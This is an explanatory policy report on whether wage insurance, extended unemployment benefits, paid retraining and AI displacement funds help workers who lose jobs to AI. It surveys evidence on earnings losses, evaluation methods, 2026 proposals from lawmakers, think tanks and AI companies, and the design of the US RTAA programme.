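# Do wage insurance and AI displacement funds help workers retrain and find new work?

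## What workers lose with their jobs, and what support exists

A displaced worker is someone who loses a job through no fault of their own because the job, the plant or the line of work has gone. The United States has had unemployment benefits for such workers since the 1930s, and has at times added training and other payments for particular groups. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would support people who lose their jobs to artificial intelligence (AI) through wage insurance, longer unemployment benefits, paid retraining or a dedicated fund. Nobody has yet tested such a scheme for AI. The evidence comes from older programmes, many of them for workers who lost their jobs to imports or a plant closure, and it covers three different outcomes: finding a new job, regaining the old income and learning new skills. A worker may find a job that pays less than the old one, or learn new skills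 and still not find work.

### What displacement costs

Every second January, the US government surveys a large sample of households about jobs lost in this way. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) reports that 7.4 million people lost such jobs from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 3.3 million had been with their employer for at least three years. By January 2026, 66.1% of that group were working again, 18.3% were unemployed and the rest had left the labour force. Among those aged 25 to 54, 72.9% had work, compared with 57.3% of those aged 55 to 64. Many who found work had taken a pay cut, which a re-employment rate does not show. Among people who had gone from one full-time job to another, only about 49% earned as much as before, down from about 62% in the survey two years earlier.

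A survey like this cannot show how long the pay cut lasts, or what people would have earned had they kept their jobs. *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) is the classic attempt to measure both. It uses employers' earnings records for 5% of Pennsylvania's workers from 1974 to 1986. It compares 6,435 people who left a firm in the 1980s after at least six years there, when its workforce had shrunk by 30% or more, with people who stayed with one employer throughout.

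For example, workers who left at the end of 1981 earned on average $2,804 a year less than the stayers in the late 1970s and $8,008 less in 1986. The estimated cost of losing the job is the increase in that gap, about $5,200 a year (in 1987 dollars). Across the whole sample, the loss was about 40% of former earnings in the first year and 27% in the fifth, and it barely shrank after the third. Nearly everyone who returned to work had a stable job within a year and a half, so time without work explained at most a quarter of the loss these workers could expect by retirement, and lower pay explained the rest. *Sources of displaced workers' long-term earnings losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) also found that lower hourly wages were the main cause of losses for people who lost jobs in the Great Recession, and that those wages recovered slowly if at all.

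Jacobson and his co-authors offered several reasons why competent workers might earn less at a new firm after a layoff. Some skills are useful only at the old firm. Some workers had searched for years to find a job that suited them unusually well. Some had earned a union wage that the next employer did not pay, and some had accepted low pay when young in return for high pay later, which they lost when they were laid off.

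The Pennsylvania figures do not represent all displaced workers. Workers with such long service made up only about 18% of displacements nationally, and many of the cases came from the metal industries, where losses were worst. But the three economists also left out about a quarter of leavers, who never again showed earnings in the state's records. Including them would have raised the losses by about 15 percentage points.

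A larger problem is that the average loss can be far from what most workers experience. Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusters and Casualties*, followed 15,500 West German workers whose firms closed between 2000 and 2005. They compared each worker with a weighted mix of similar people whose firms stayed open and whose earnings had previously followed the same path. Over five years, the displaced workers lost an average of 1.26 years' worth of earnings, but the most common loss was only 0.28 years, or about three months' pay. A minority with catastrophic losses pulled the average up, while 3,631 workers earned more than their comparison group. Older and less educated workers did worse on average, but all the characteristics the researchers could observe beforehand, including age, education, occupation and firm, explained just 17% of the variation in losses. A scheme that selects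 people by age or schooling will therefore pay many who would have been fine without it and miss many who are in serious trouble.

### Some of the tasks, or the whole job

Most jobs combine several tasks. A customer service agent looks up accounts, explains bills, types notes, decides on refunds and calms people down. If software takes over the notes and look-ups, each agent can handle more calls. The employer may then keep fewer agents, or may keep them all if cheaper service brings in more business. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury, describes both effects and concludes that research cannot yet determine the net result. An agent who loses her job can apply to another call centre, where her experience still has some value.

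When a job is fully automated, machines do all the tasks the worker was paid to do, so the employer no longer needs anyone in the post. Other employers can buy the same software. If they do, even a worker with fifteen years of experience can't find work in the old occupation and has to start again in another, competing with people who already know it.

The Pennsylvania records give a rough idea of the size of that difference. Five years after losing their jobs, manufacturing workers who had found work in the same narrow industry were losing 17% of their former earnings, while those who had to leave manufacturing were losing 38%. The comparison is imperfect because those who left may have been workers whom other factories turned down, and because it is based on industries rather than occupations. Workers from finance, insurance and real estate, where employment was growing, lost only 3.5%.

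Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels, economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, used surveys that followed more than 20,000 Americans over four decades to study workers who lost jobs in occupations that technology was shrinking. Over the next ten years, these workers' real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who never lost a job, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects*. Many moved into more routine work, because the technology that eliminated their jobs had also made their skills less valuable. These occupations mostly shrank rather than vanished, so workers could well lose more from full automation.

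### AI and jobs at the end of 2026

So far the US labour market shows no collapse. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although payrolls fell by 6,000 that month, as HRD America reported in December. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*), a small number compared with 7.4 million displaced workers in three years. The count includes only announced layoffs for which the company named AI, so it misses unfilled vacancies and teams that shrink as people leave. It may also include layoffs that AI didn't cause, since companies sometimes use AI as an excuse for cuts made for other reasons, as DG Trésor points out.

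AI exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or help with; it does not by itself show that jobs will disappear. Since 2025, people who lost jobs with high AI exposure have taken about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, and they were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later, according to research by Mei described in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The delay in returning to full-time work was about five weeks for those aged 35 and over and about three weeks for younger people.

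For young workers, the problem seems to be getting hired at all. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found no economy-wide displacement in payroll records covering millions of US workers through June 2026. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. In France, the Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. How much of this is due to AI is still disputed. If the pattern is real, it is a problem for every scheme in this field, because people who have never been hired have no lost job to insure.

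Even if there are few AI layoffs in 2026, a support scheme could still be needed later. Goldman's Joseph Briggs estimates that AI could displace up to 9% of workers over the whole transition, and finds that companies have historically waited for downturns to automate (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). The layoffs may therefore come together, when other employers are not hiring either.

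### Four kinds of support, and one worker

Suppose a 45-year-old customer service agent earns $50,000 a year, or about $960 a week, and her employer automates the whole call floor and lets her go. So far, though, employment of older workers in such jobs has held steady or grown, according to figures published by SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute.

She can first turn to unemployment insurance (UI), which temporarily replaces part of her former wage while she has no job. States run it within a federal framework and fund it mainly from payroll taxes. To qualify, she must have earned enough over roughly the past year and must keep looking for work. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks, but Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina stop at 12, according to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*. If her state replaced half her wage, she would get about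 $480 a week, or $12,500 over 26 weeks and $5,800 over 12. Many states pay less than half. She may also never apply. In 2022 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that almost three quarters of unemployed people who were potentially eligible had not applied. UI ends when she takes a job, even if the job pays badly.

Wage insurance starts at that point, with temporary payments that cover part of the gap between the old wage and a lower wage in a new job. Suppose she finds work as a hotel receptionist at $40,000. A scheme that covered half the gap for two years would add $5,000 a year. Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024) describes a US scheme that ran on about those terms, Reemployment Trade Adjustment Assistance (RTAA). Our agent could not have used it, because it was for workers aged 50 and over who had lost their jobs to foreign trade, and she is 45 and lost hers to software.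 Because the payment depends on how much a worker's wage actually falls, wage insurance avoids some of the guesswork about who will be hit hardest. But it doesn't help people who find no job, and it provides no training beyond what workers learn in the new job.

Paid retraining covers the cost of a course and usually some income while the worker attends it. RTAA belonged to a larger programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which offered this to workers of any age who had lost jobs to foreign competition. It extended their unemployment benefits on the condition that they trained. If the agent spent a year learning to be a medical technician on $480 a week, she would receive about $25,000, half her old salary, and pay no tuition. She would then start her new occupation at 46, with about twenty years to earn back what the year had cost her. The plan depends on her choosing an occupation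 that is still hiring when she finishes and that AI does not take over next.

A displacement fund is money set aside in advance, from contributions, levies or taxes, to pay for income support and retraining after layoffs. What the agent receives depends on the fund's rules. It could give her any of the benefits above, or a counsellor who starts helping her before her last day. Suppose, for illustration, that employers paid in 0.3% of wages, or $150 a year for someone on her salary. A $15,000 package would use up one year's contributions for a hundred workers, so the fund would stay solvent if one worker in a hundred needed it each year. If five did, as in the recession pattern that Briggs describes, it would need large reserves or another source of money.

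### How to tell whether a programme worked

If the agent takes the course and then finds a good job, she might have found one anyway. In Goldman's long-run data, displaced workers who took a vocational or technical programme within three years had about 2 percentage points more wage growth over the following decade and were 10 points less likely to become unemployed again. The courses may have caused this, or people who sign up may be healthier, more determined or better off than those who don't, and so would have done better anyway. To measure a programme's effect, researchers need to compare participants with similar people who did not get the help for some reason unrelated to their prospects.

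The most direct way to measure whether support helps is to offer it to workers at random. A Canadian trial of wage insurance, the Earnings Supplement Project, offered payments to a random sample of displaced workers in five cities. With enough people, the workers who get the offer and those who don't start out alike, so a later difference in their employment or earnings is the effect of the offer. That effect is measured across everyone who got the offer, including people who never used it.

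Governments rarely assign benefits by lottery, but an age cutoff can work almost as well for measuring a benefit's effect. A worker who loses her job at 49 is much like one who loses hers at 51, but only the second could get American wage insurance. If employment jumps at exactly 50, the insurance is probably the reason, unless something else changes at that age. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which keeps some people out of work. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, therefore also measured the change in employment at 50 among workers whose layoffs the government had refused to certify for trade assistance. Those workers faced the same disability rules but could not get wage insurance, so subtracting their change from that of the certified workers isolates the effect of the insurance. The result applies to people around 50 and is weak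 evidence about someone of 30.

Researchers can also estimate the effect of support by comparing applicants assigned to lenient and strict officials. For example, an agency might assign applications in rotation, so that each official's applicants are alike on average. If one official approves 80% of applications and another approves 50%, then for 30 of every 100 applicants, approval depends on which official they get. If the lenient official's applicants later earn $900 a year more on average, dividing by 0.30 gives an effect of $3,000 a year for each extra person approved. This calculation assumes that officials affect applicants only through the approval decision. It also measures the effect only on borderline applicants. The strongest and weakest, on whom both officials would agree, may gain more or less.

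## What has been proposed for workers displaced by AI

No US proposal to insure workers against losing their jobs to AI was in force at the start of December 2026. Some are bills in Congress, and the rest are papers by economists, think tanks and AI companies. Several of the papers give no benefit amounts.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress introduced a series of bills on AI and jobs in 2026, many of them about training, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. The Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act is broader. Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released it on 23 October 2026, with Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren as co-sponsors. The Senate Finance Committee's press release, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), describes it as draft legislation.

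Much of Wyden's bill would reform ordinary unemployment insurance. It would set federal minimum standards for benefits, extend payments in downturns and cover more kinds of worker. People still not covered, such as some gig workers, could claim a jobseeker's allowance. These provisions would apply whether or not AI had caused the job loss. Only one programme, Transition Wages, is specifically for workers displaced by AI, and it would support them while they study or retrain.

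The UI provisions build on an earlier Senate bill, the *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025*, which would set minimums for the number of weeks a state pays benefits, the share of wages it replaces and its maximum benefit. These minimums would matter most in states such as Florida, where payments now stop after 12 weeks.

*Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that unemployment insurance could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, compared with the usual maximum of 26 weeks today. Transition Wages could add up to 26 weeks for people who retrain. The article also cites a Roll Call report that income support could last up to two years during retraining, and that a pilot programme would help with tuition. Two years is usually long enough to complete an associate degree, while six months is long enough for a short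 certificate.

Transition Wages would pay people while they train. Despite its name, it is not wage insurance, because the committee's description doesn't mention topping up the pay of someone who takes a lower-paying job.

Two other Senate bills concentrate on training. One is the Make AI Work for Americans Act, which Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced in September 2026. The Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), a collection of supporters' statements, describes a proposed AI Horizon Fund, financed by a tax on large technology companies. The bill would fund job training, paid work that leads to a credential, higher unemployment benefits and more national service jobs. Gene Sperling, a former White House economic adviser, writes in the collection that national service could give experience to entry-level workers whom AI is squeezing out. Few other proposals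 offer anything to people who have never been hired.

Mark Warner of Virginia sponsored the other bill, the *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026*. It would amend the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), the 2014 law behind most federally funded job training, and create a national board to support training and education in response to AI.

Blake thinks Wyden's bill may face long odds in the Republican-controlled Finance Committee. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

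### Papers from economists, think tanks and AI companies

Some authors want a new scheme just for AI. In *Resilient by Design* (2025), Ioana Marinescu, a labour economist at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes AI Adjustment Insurance, which would give workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. Her model is Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), according to the introduction to an interview with her, Empiricrafting's *Ioana Marinescu on Insuring Workers*. TAA combined the same three kinds of help, so its record is unusually relevant to her plan.

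AI Frontiers' guest commentary *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (2025) proposes AI Displacement Insurance, which is a displacement fund rather than wage insurance, despite the similar name. All workers would have to belong, including freelancers and gig workers. Employees would contribute through payroll and independent contractors through their quarterly tax payments. The size and duration of benefits could depend on a worker's former earnings, chances of finding a job and need for retraining. Companies that use a lot of AI would pay in more, which the commentary concedes could put smaller firms off adopting the technology.

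It also suggests that beneficiaries who earn a great deal within five years, for example more than $400,000 a year, should pay part of their income back to the fund. Very few displaced workers will earn that much, so this would probably raise little money.

The economist Robert Litan calls his proposal transition insurance. In autumn 2026 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published his *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, which adds details and cost estimates to a strategy for protecting workers from disruption caused by AI.

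Other proposals start with unemployment insurance (UI), which almost everyone in this debate considers inadequate. Equitable Growth points out that UI was never designed to handle large, prolonged disruptions or to retrain workers. In *AI Disruption Plan*, Horwitz and Moller (2026), of the centrist think tank Third Way, propose a national UI system with a guaranteed minimum benefit, wider eligibility and payments that last longer when layoffs jump. They also propose federal wage insurance for people "over a certain age" who have to take a lower-paid job because of AI. They don't specify the age, but their example is a 56-year-old worker. For training, they favour apprenticeships and would create a "Flagship Apprenticeship University" in every state to organise them.

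*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes letting certified unions and other worker organisations set up "worker choice" funds that pay unemployment benefits, match people with jobs and connect them with retraining. Workers could choose one of these funds over the state's, and their payroll contributions would go with them. The state would transfer enough money to union funds to cover benefits for the people enrolled. Hertel-Fernandez wants the scheme to strengthen unions as well as support the unemployed, and he expects union-run services to lead people towards well-paid jobs with union contracts.

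The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI both propose support that grows as conditions get worse. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) sorts policies into tiers by unemployment rate. Tier 1 is for an economy with about 5% unemployment in which many workers are changing jobs. It includes wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that keep and redeploy staff, and easier entry into licensed occupations. It also includes investment accounts for every American, which people could draw on for retraining or moving house. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts would grow too slowly to cushion job losses that come soon.

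Tier 2 would apply when unemployment is about 10%. Unemployment insurance (UI) would automatically last longer, on the same terms in every state. Workers in industries hit hard by AI could get further income support, subsidised retraining and help with the cost of moving. People who had used up their UI would receive monthly payments for basic needs, as would new entrants to the workforce who could show they had searched for some time without finding a job. Anthropic proposes higher payments for those who take up work in fields with shortages, such as health care, education and child care.

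OpenAI published a blueprint, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, in April 2026. It proposes income support, wage insurance and cash payments that would start without a new law once measures of AI-related displacement passed set limits, and would wind down as the labour market recovered. OpenAI presents the ideas as a starting point for debate. This account comes from *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, public wealth fund*, QOSHE's repost of a Quartz article.

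The table compares the main terms. A dash means that the summary or account of the proposal described above gives no term.

| Proposal | Who qualifies | What it pays, and for how long | Training it finances | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marinescu: AI Adjustment Insurance | Workers displaced by AI | Extended unemployment benefits and wage insurance, for a limited time | Retraining | — |
| AI Frontiers: AI Displacement Insurance | All workers displaced by AI, including gig workers | Cash for a period that varies with past pay and job prospects | Educational courses | Payroll and contractor contributions, with more from heavy AI users |
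| Anthropic: Tier 1 | Displaced workers who take lower-paid jobs | Capped wage insurance, for a limited time | Courses for specific occupations, designed with employers | Government |
| Anthropic: Tier 2 | The unemployed, including some who have never been hired | Longer UI, then monthly payments for basic needs | Subsidised retraining in hard-hit industries | Government, with no particular tax named |
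| OpenAI: automatic triggers | People in existing or new support programmes | Income support, wage insurance and cash until the labour market recovers | — | Government, with more tax from capital and automation |
| Horwitz and Moller: Third Way plan | Older workers whose new job pays less because of AI, plus the unemployed | Temporary wage insurance, and UI that lasts longer in disruptions | Apprenticeships | Taxes on investment income |
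| Wyden: Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | The unemployed, with extra help for workers displaced by AI | UI for up to 52 weeks at 8.5% unemployment, plus up to 26 weeks while retraining | Tuition, in a pilot | A separate tax on data-centre operators |
| Hertel-Fernandez: Solidarity Insurance | Workers who choose a union-run fund | Unemployment benefits | Retraining through the fund | Employers, workers and federal subsidies |

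### What one worker would receive

The 45-year-old customer service agent who earned $50,000 would fare differently under these plans. Suppose her state pays half her wage for 26 weeks, and Transition Wages pays at the same rate for another 26. Under Wyden's bill she could then study for a year on about $25,000, but if she took the $40,000 hotel job straight away, she would get nothing further from either programme.

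By contrast, the hotel job would entitle her to wage insurance. Third Way's version might exclude her for being too young, since the earlier American scheme started at age 50. Anthropic's version has no age limit and does not require that AI caused the job loss. Under the terms used above, it would pay her $5,000 a year, although Anthropic has not specified the cap.

Under OpenAI's plan, the help a laid-off call-center worker received would depend on how many other people had lost their jobs. If her employer automated her job when displacement was above a set limit, she might receive income support, wage insurance and cash. These extra payments would not start if displacement was below the limit.

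The unemployment rate can also be a poor trigger when job losses are concentrated in a few occupations. The US labour force is about 170 million people. If software put two million call-centre workers out of work at once and none of them found another job, unemployment would rise from 4.0% to about 5.2%, far below the 8.5% at which Wyden's bill would allow 52 weeks of UI. A trigger based on each state's rate could take effect sooner in states with many call centres, but Anthropic warns that the present extended benefits system, which uses state rates, can start late and unevenly.

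A measure of AI-related displacement would in principle avoid this problem, but the government would first have to build one. Anthropic itself says that official statistics do not yet track AI's adoption or its effects on jobs quickly or closely enough. Layoffs that companies have blamed on AI would be a weak basis for a trigger, because some employers could gain from changing their explanation if billions of dollars in benefits, or a new tax, depended on it.

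### What the AI companies have at stake

AI companies that propose these schemes have an interest in who pays for them. The companies bear only a small part of the cost if the money comes from general taxation, but with a levy on AI use they either pay it or pass it on to customers, who may then buy less. They also have a reason to favour schemes that make job losses easier for the public to accept, since anger about layoffs could lead to restrictions on their products.

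Anthropic would have the government pay for wage insurance. The company says it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share", but does not give an amount. It lists possible new taxes, including levies on AI use and a broad consumption tax, only for the most severe scenario. Households would bear much of a consumption tax, including those where someone had just lost a job.

OpenAI is more specific on this point. It proposes that AI companies help finance a public wealth fund in which every American would have a stake, and it proposes charges tied to the use of automated workers. But these charges might fall mainly on businesses that install the software, such as call centres, and only indirectly on the companies that sell it.

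Some policy experts have ties to AI companies. Marinescu sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board. Anthropic is a launch partner of RAISE US, a $500 million fund for workers affected by AI that former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo set up in 2026, according to Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI*. Raimondo has endorsed Kelly's bill, which would tax the AI industry. These ties don't show that the advice is bad, and any company would consult economists who know the subject.

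The companies sometimes argue against their own short-term interests. Anthropic says that if unemployment reached about 10%, it would support government rules to slow the displacement of workers, provided they applied to every firm. Such rules would limit Anthropic's sales, though applying them to every firm would also protect it from losing business to competitors.

Jacobs and Imas (2026), two economists at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, evaluated eleven policies in *Economic Policy for AGI*. A separate DeepMind paper with the same title used a team of AI agents to assess 24 policies and favoured a negative income tax, under which the government pays people whose income falls below a certain level. This would help a worker whose income fell far enough, whatever the reason. It would do less for someone whose salary fell from $120,000 to $80,000, a loss that wage insurance could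 partly cover.

### The argument behind the proposals

Most of these plans depend on the same argument, although their authors seldom set it out in full. It has six premises:

1. Displacement causes lasting losses of earnings.
2. Paying part of the wage gap speeds the return to work without leaving people in worse jobs.
3. Paid training leads to better work.
4. Officials can identify the workers who are eligible.
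5. The scheme can pay even when many people claim at once.
6. There are jobs for displaced workers to move to.

A plan can still help workers if some of the six premises are false. Longer unemployment insurance, for instance, helps them pay rent even if training turns out to be useless. But each proposal depends on one or two premises, and would do little of what it is meant to do if those were false.

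There is already fairly good evidence that displaced workers suffer lasting earnings losses, at least among those with long service and a minority of others. This is a reason to help them, but a temporary payment can replace only a small part of such a loss. If a worker earns $10,000 a year less than her old pay for the 20 years until she turns 65, she loses $200,000. Two years of wage insurance at half the gap would replace $10,000 of that, or 5%. To make much difference to long-term earnings, a short scheme therefore has to change which jobs people get or how soon they get them.

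Wage insurance therefore depends on the second premise. Third Way and Anthropic's Tier 1 rely most on wage insurance, and it makes up a third of Marinescu's package. Horwitz and Moller expect the payments to encourage a quick return to work. But the top-up could lead the agent to take the $40,000 job and give up a search that would have found her one at $48,000. Anthropic reports that the American evidence is favourable and that studies from Canada and Germany are less encouraging.

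Wyden's Transition Wages, Warner's bill and most of Kelly's can succeed only if training works. The same is true of the new fund proposed in AI Displacement Insurance, which argues that displaced workers will need extensive retraining to enter entirely new fields. Anthropic, however, notes that the evidence on traditional government retraining is mixed and limits its Tier 1 grants to sectoral training, meaning courses that employers help design for occupations in demand.

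Solon and Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator, reject the whole approach. Their article *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, first published in the Wall Street Journal, argues that such safety nets have failed before and could leave millions of workers idle. These are separate claims, since training could fail to raise pay without keeping people out of work for long, and generous benefits could keep people out of work even if the training was excellent. Marinescu replies to the second claim that research generally finds benefits have only a limited effect on how long people stay out of work, and that this effect matters less if jobs are scarce. Her reply doesn't help the case for retraining, which depends on what the courses achieve.

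AI Adjustment Insurance, AI Displacement Insurance, Third Way's wage insurance and Transition Wages are all reserved for workers displaced by AI, so officials would need to identify those workers. If the agent's employer installs the software, moves some calls abroad and loses a big client in the same year, officials would have to decide which of these caused her to lose her job. AI Displacement Insurance would also set benefits by each person's chances of finding work, and the German plant closures showed how hard it is to predict who will do badly.

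Anthropic's wage insurance and Solidarity Insurance would cover displaced or unemployed workers in general, which mostly avoids the need to establish whether AI caused a job loss. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* and The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* both favour general protection over a special scheme for workers displaced by AI.

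Financing is the main weakness of the funds that rely on contributions. The AI Frontiers commentary itself warns that automation could shrink the payroll that supports social insurance just as claims rise. It proposes an extra charge on heavy AI users to fill the gap but gives no rates, so it is unclear whether the charge would raise enough.

Solidarity Insurance has a similar problem because a union's fund could cover mostly one occupation. A single piece of software could put a large share of the people in a call-centre union's fund out of work in the same year, whereas a state fund spreads that risk over nurses, builders and shop workers as well. The plan therefore depends on the state transfers and federal subsidies that Hertel-Fernandez proposes. Litan's transition insurance also needs risk to be spread widely if it is to be as affordable as he claims in his title. OpenAI's triggers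 are designed to concentrate spending in the worst years, when the government would need reserves, borrowing or new revenue.

All the plans that aim to get people back to work rest on the assumption that jobs will be available. Third Way relies on it most openly. Horwitz and Moller write that AI "will almost certainly" follow earlier technologies, which caused disruption more than permanent job loss, and their plan has no separate provision in case it does not. Kelly's national service jobs would directly create some work if other jobs were scarce, but the government would have to keep paying for them.

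Anthropic says that if AI becomes a general substitute for human labour, there may be no realistic combination of retraining and job matching that restores full employment. Wage insurance would then be of little use. For this scenario, Anthropic proposes a third tier of policies, and Marinescu proposes the Digital Dividend, a small universal payment that could grow.

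## How wage insurance works

Wage insurance schemes differ in their limits, but the basic calculation is nearly always the same. Call the old wage w0, the lower wage in the new job w, and the subsidy rate s, which is the share of the gap that the government covers. While the payments last, the worker's income is:

w + s(w0 − w)

With s = 0.5, the customer service agent whose pay falls from $50,000 to $40,000 gets $5,000 a year, which brings her income to $45,000. If her new job paid $50,000 or more, she would get nothing.

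Rearranging the formula gives (1 − s)w + s × w0, so at s = 0.5, each extra dollar of pay in the new job adds only 50 cents to the worker's income. The top-up shrinks by the other 50 cents. Taking a job at $42,000 rather than $40,000 therefore raises the worker's income by $1,000 a year instead of $2,000. Much of the debate over wage insurance concerns how far this side effect changes people's choices.

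### What RTAA paid, and to whom

RTAA, the wage insurance program within Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), used this formula with s = 0.5 and added limits, which CustomsMobile's *Title 20* reproduces from the federal regulations. Recipients had to be at least 50, work for a different employer and earn no more than $50,000 a year in the new job. Payments ended after two years or $10,000, whichever came first. The two years began when the worker started the new job or used up her unemployment benefits, whichever was earlier. Someone who found a job six months after her benefits ran out could therefore receive top-ups for only 18 months.

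If the agent had been 50 and lost her job to trade, these limits would not have reduced her payments, since two years at $5,000 comes to exactly $10,000. Hyman and colleagues report that 85% of recipients never reached the maximum, and that the trade-displaced workers in their sample had earned only about $45,000 on average.

Better-paid workers would have done much worse under RTAA. Under the formula alone, someone whose pay fell from $80,000 to $50,000 would get $15,000 a year. She would just qualify for RTAA, which allowed new wages of up to $50,000, but she would reach the $10,000 limit after eight months and get nothing for the other sixteen. A programmer whose pay fell from $150,000 to $90,000 would get $30,000 a year under the formula and nothing from RTAA. To qualify, he would have to take a job paying $50,000 or less, and the $10,000 would run out in about ten weeks.

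TAA has certified no new groups of workers since July 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022). A bill to revive it, the U.S. House of Representatives' *TAA Modernization Act* (2026), would raise the wage ceiling to $70,000 and the maximum payment to $20,000, and adjust both for inflation. The bill would double the payment to the worker whose pay fell from $80,000, but the programmer would still get nothing. All 29 sponsors listed in LegiScan's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026) are Democrats, and the bill was still in committee in September.

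| Old and new wage | Pay lost over two years | RTAA's payment | Share of the loss | Payment under the 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 to $40,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | 50% | $10,000 |
| $80,000 to $50,000 | $60,000 | $10,000 | 17% | $20,000 |
| $150,000 to $90,000 | $120,000 | $0 | 0% | $0 |

RTAA's ceiling also meant that a worker could lose income by taking a better-paid job. If the worker who used to earn $80,000 took a job at $50,000, the top-up would bring her first-year income to $60,000. If she took one at $52,000, she would get no top-up. Hyman and colleagues looked for new wages clustered around the ceiling and found no sign of this, perhaps because few people knew the rule well enough to exploit it.

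Other rules also put office workers at a disadvantage. The wage calculation left out bonuses, so workers got nothing for losing one, even if it was large. Service workers could not qualify under petitions filed from July 2021, according to the Department of Labor's *TEGL 24 20 Attachment 1*, a guidance letter to the states. The $50,000 ceiling dates from the 2002 pilot, whose text is on GovInfo. Congress kept it at that level for twenty years, except between 2009 and 2011, when it was $55,000, while consumer prices rose by more than 60%.

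There is a case for some ceiling, because without one taxpayers would give $30,000 a year to a programmer who still earns $90,000, while a cleaner whose pay fell from $30,000 to $27,000 would get $1,500. Robert Litan, who has promoted wage insurance for decades, concedes in *Wage insurance* (2015) that low-paid workers would gain little from it, and says they need education and training instead. But a scheme for workers displaced by AI that copied RTAA's limits would do very little for programmers, analysts or lawyers.

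### Where the idea came from

Much of the early interest in wage insurance came from people who wanted freer trade and knew it would hurt some workers. The oldest proposal that Hyman and colleagues could find dates from 1984. Robert Lawrence and Litan made another in 1986. In *A Prescription to Relieve Worker Anxiety*, Kletzer and Litan (2001) argued that Congress and the public would not accept more trade liberalisation until the government did more for people who lost their jobs. They saw Congress's failure to approve fast-track authority for trade deals in 1997 as a warning.

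Kletzer and Litan's plan was much broader than the law that followed. They wanted to cover full-time workers displaced for any reason from jobs they had held for at least two years, and to subsidise their health insurance while they were unemployed. The pilot that Congress created in 2002 covered only workers aged 50 and over who had lost jobs to trade and found new ones within 26 weeks. The age limit reflected a view that retraining older workers was less effective and cost society more. Few people used the pilot. RTAA replaced it in 2009 and dropped the 26-week deadline.

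By 2005 companies were also moving office work abroad. Brookings' *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring* proposed covering half of a worker's wage loss, up to $10,000 a year for two years, which was twice RTAA's later maximum.

President Obama proposed a national scheme in 2016, but Congress did not pass it. It had much the same limits as RTAA but would also have covered workers whose job losses were not caused by trade. Some worker advocates were wary. In *Is Wage Insurance a Worthwhile Option for Displaced Workers?*, NELP recalled that earlier supporters had wanted wage insurance to replace unemployment insurance (UI) or to reduce opposition to trade, and welcomed Obama's proposal to add it to existing help.

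Wandner (2016) explains in *Wage Insurance as a Policy Option in the United States* that supporters call wage insurance "insurance" because they see it as social insurance, like unemployment insurance, rather than as an income transfer. There is hardly any private market for it.

### What the payment does to a job search

Economists usually analyse wage insurance with a model of job search that goes back to a 1970 paper by John McCall. Job offers arrive at random, some better than others. The job seeker decides how hard to look and which offers to take. Looking harder makes an offer more likely, but each further bit of effort costs more than the last. Her best strategy is to set a reservation wage, the lowest wage at which she will accept an offer, and take the first job that pays at least that much. At exactly that wage, accepting and refusing are equally good:

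income from the job − benefits while searching + cost of searching = expected gain from a better offer later

The left side is what she gives up by refusing, and the right side is what she hopes to get by holding out. Wage insurance raises the first and lowers the second, so her reservation wage falls. If she refuses a $40,000 job, she gives up the $5,000 top-up as well as the wage. She also gains less by holding out for better pay, because the top-up shrinks by 50 cents for each extra dollar she earns, until her pay reaches $50,000.

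She also has more reason to look for work. Unemployment benefits pay her at a rate of about $25,000 a year, so the $40,000 job would raise her income by $15,000. With the top-up, the job would raise it by $20,000, a third more, and she may spend more time applying as a result. Hyman and colleagues prove that, in this model, wage insurance always lowers the reservation wage and raises search effort.

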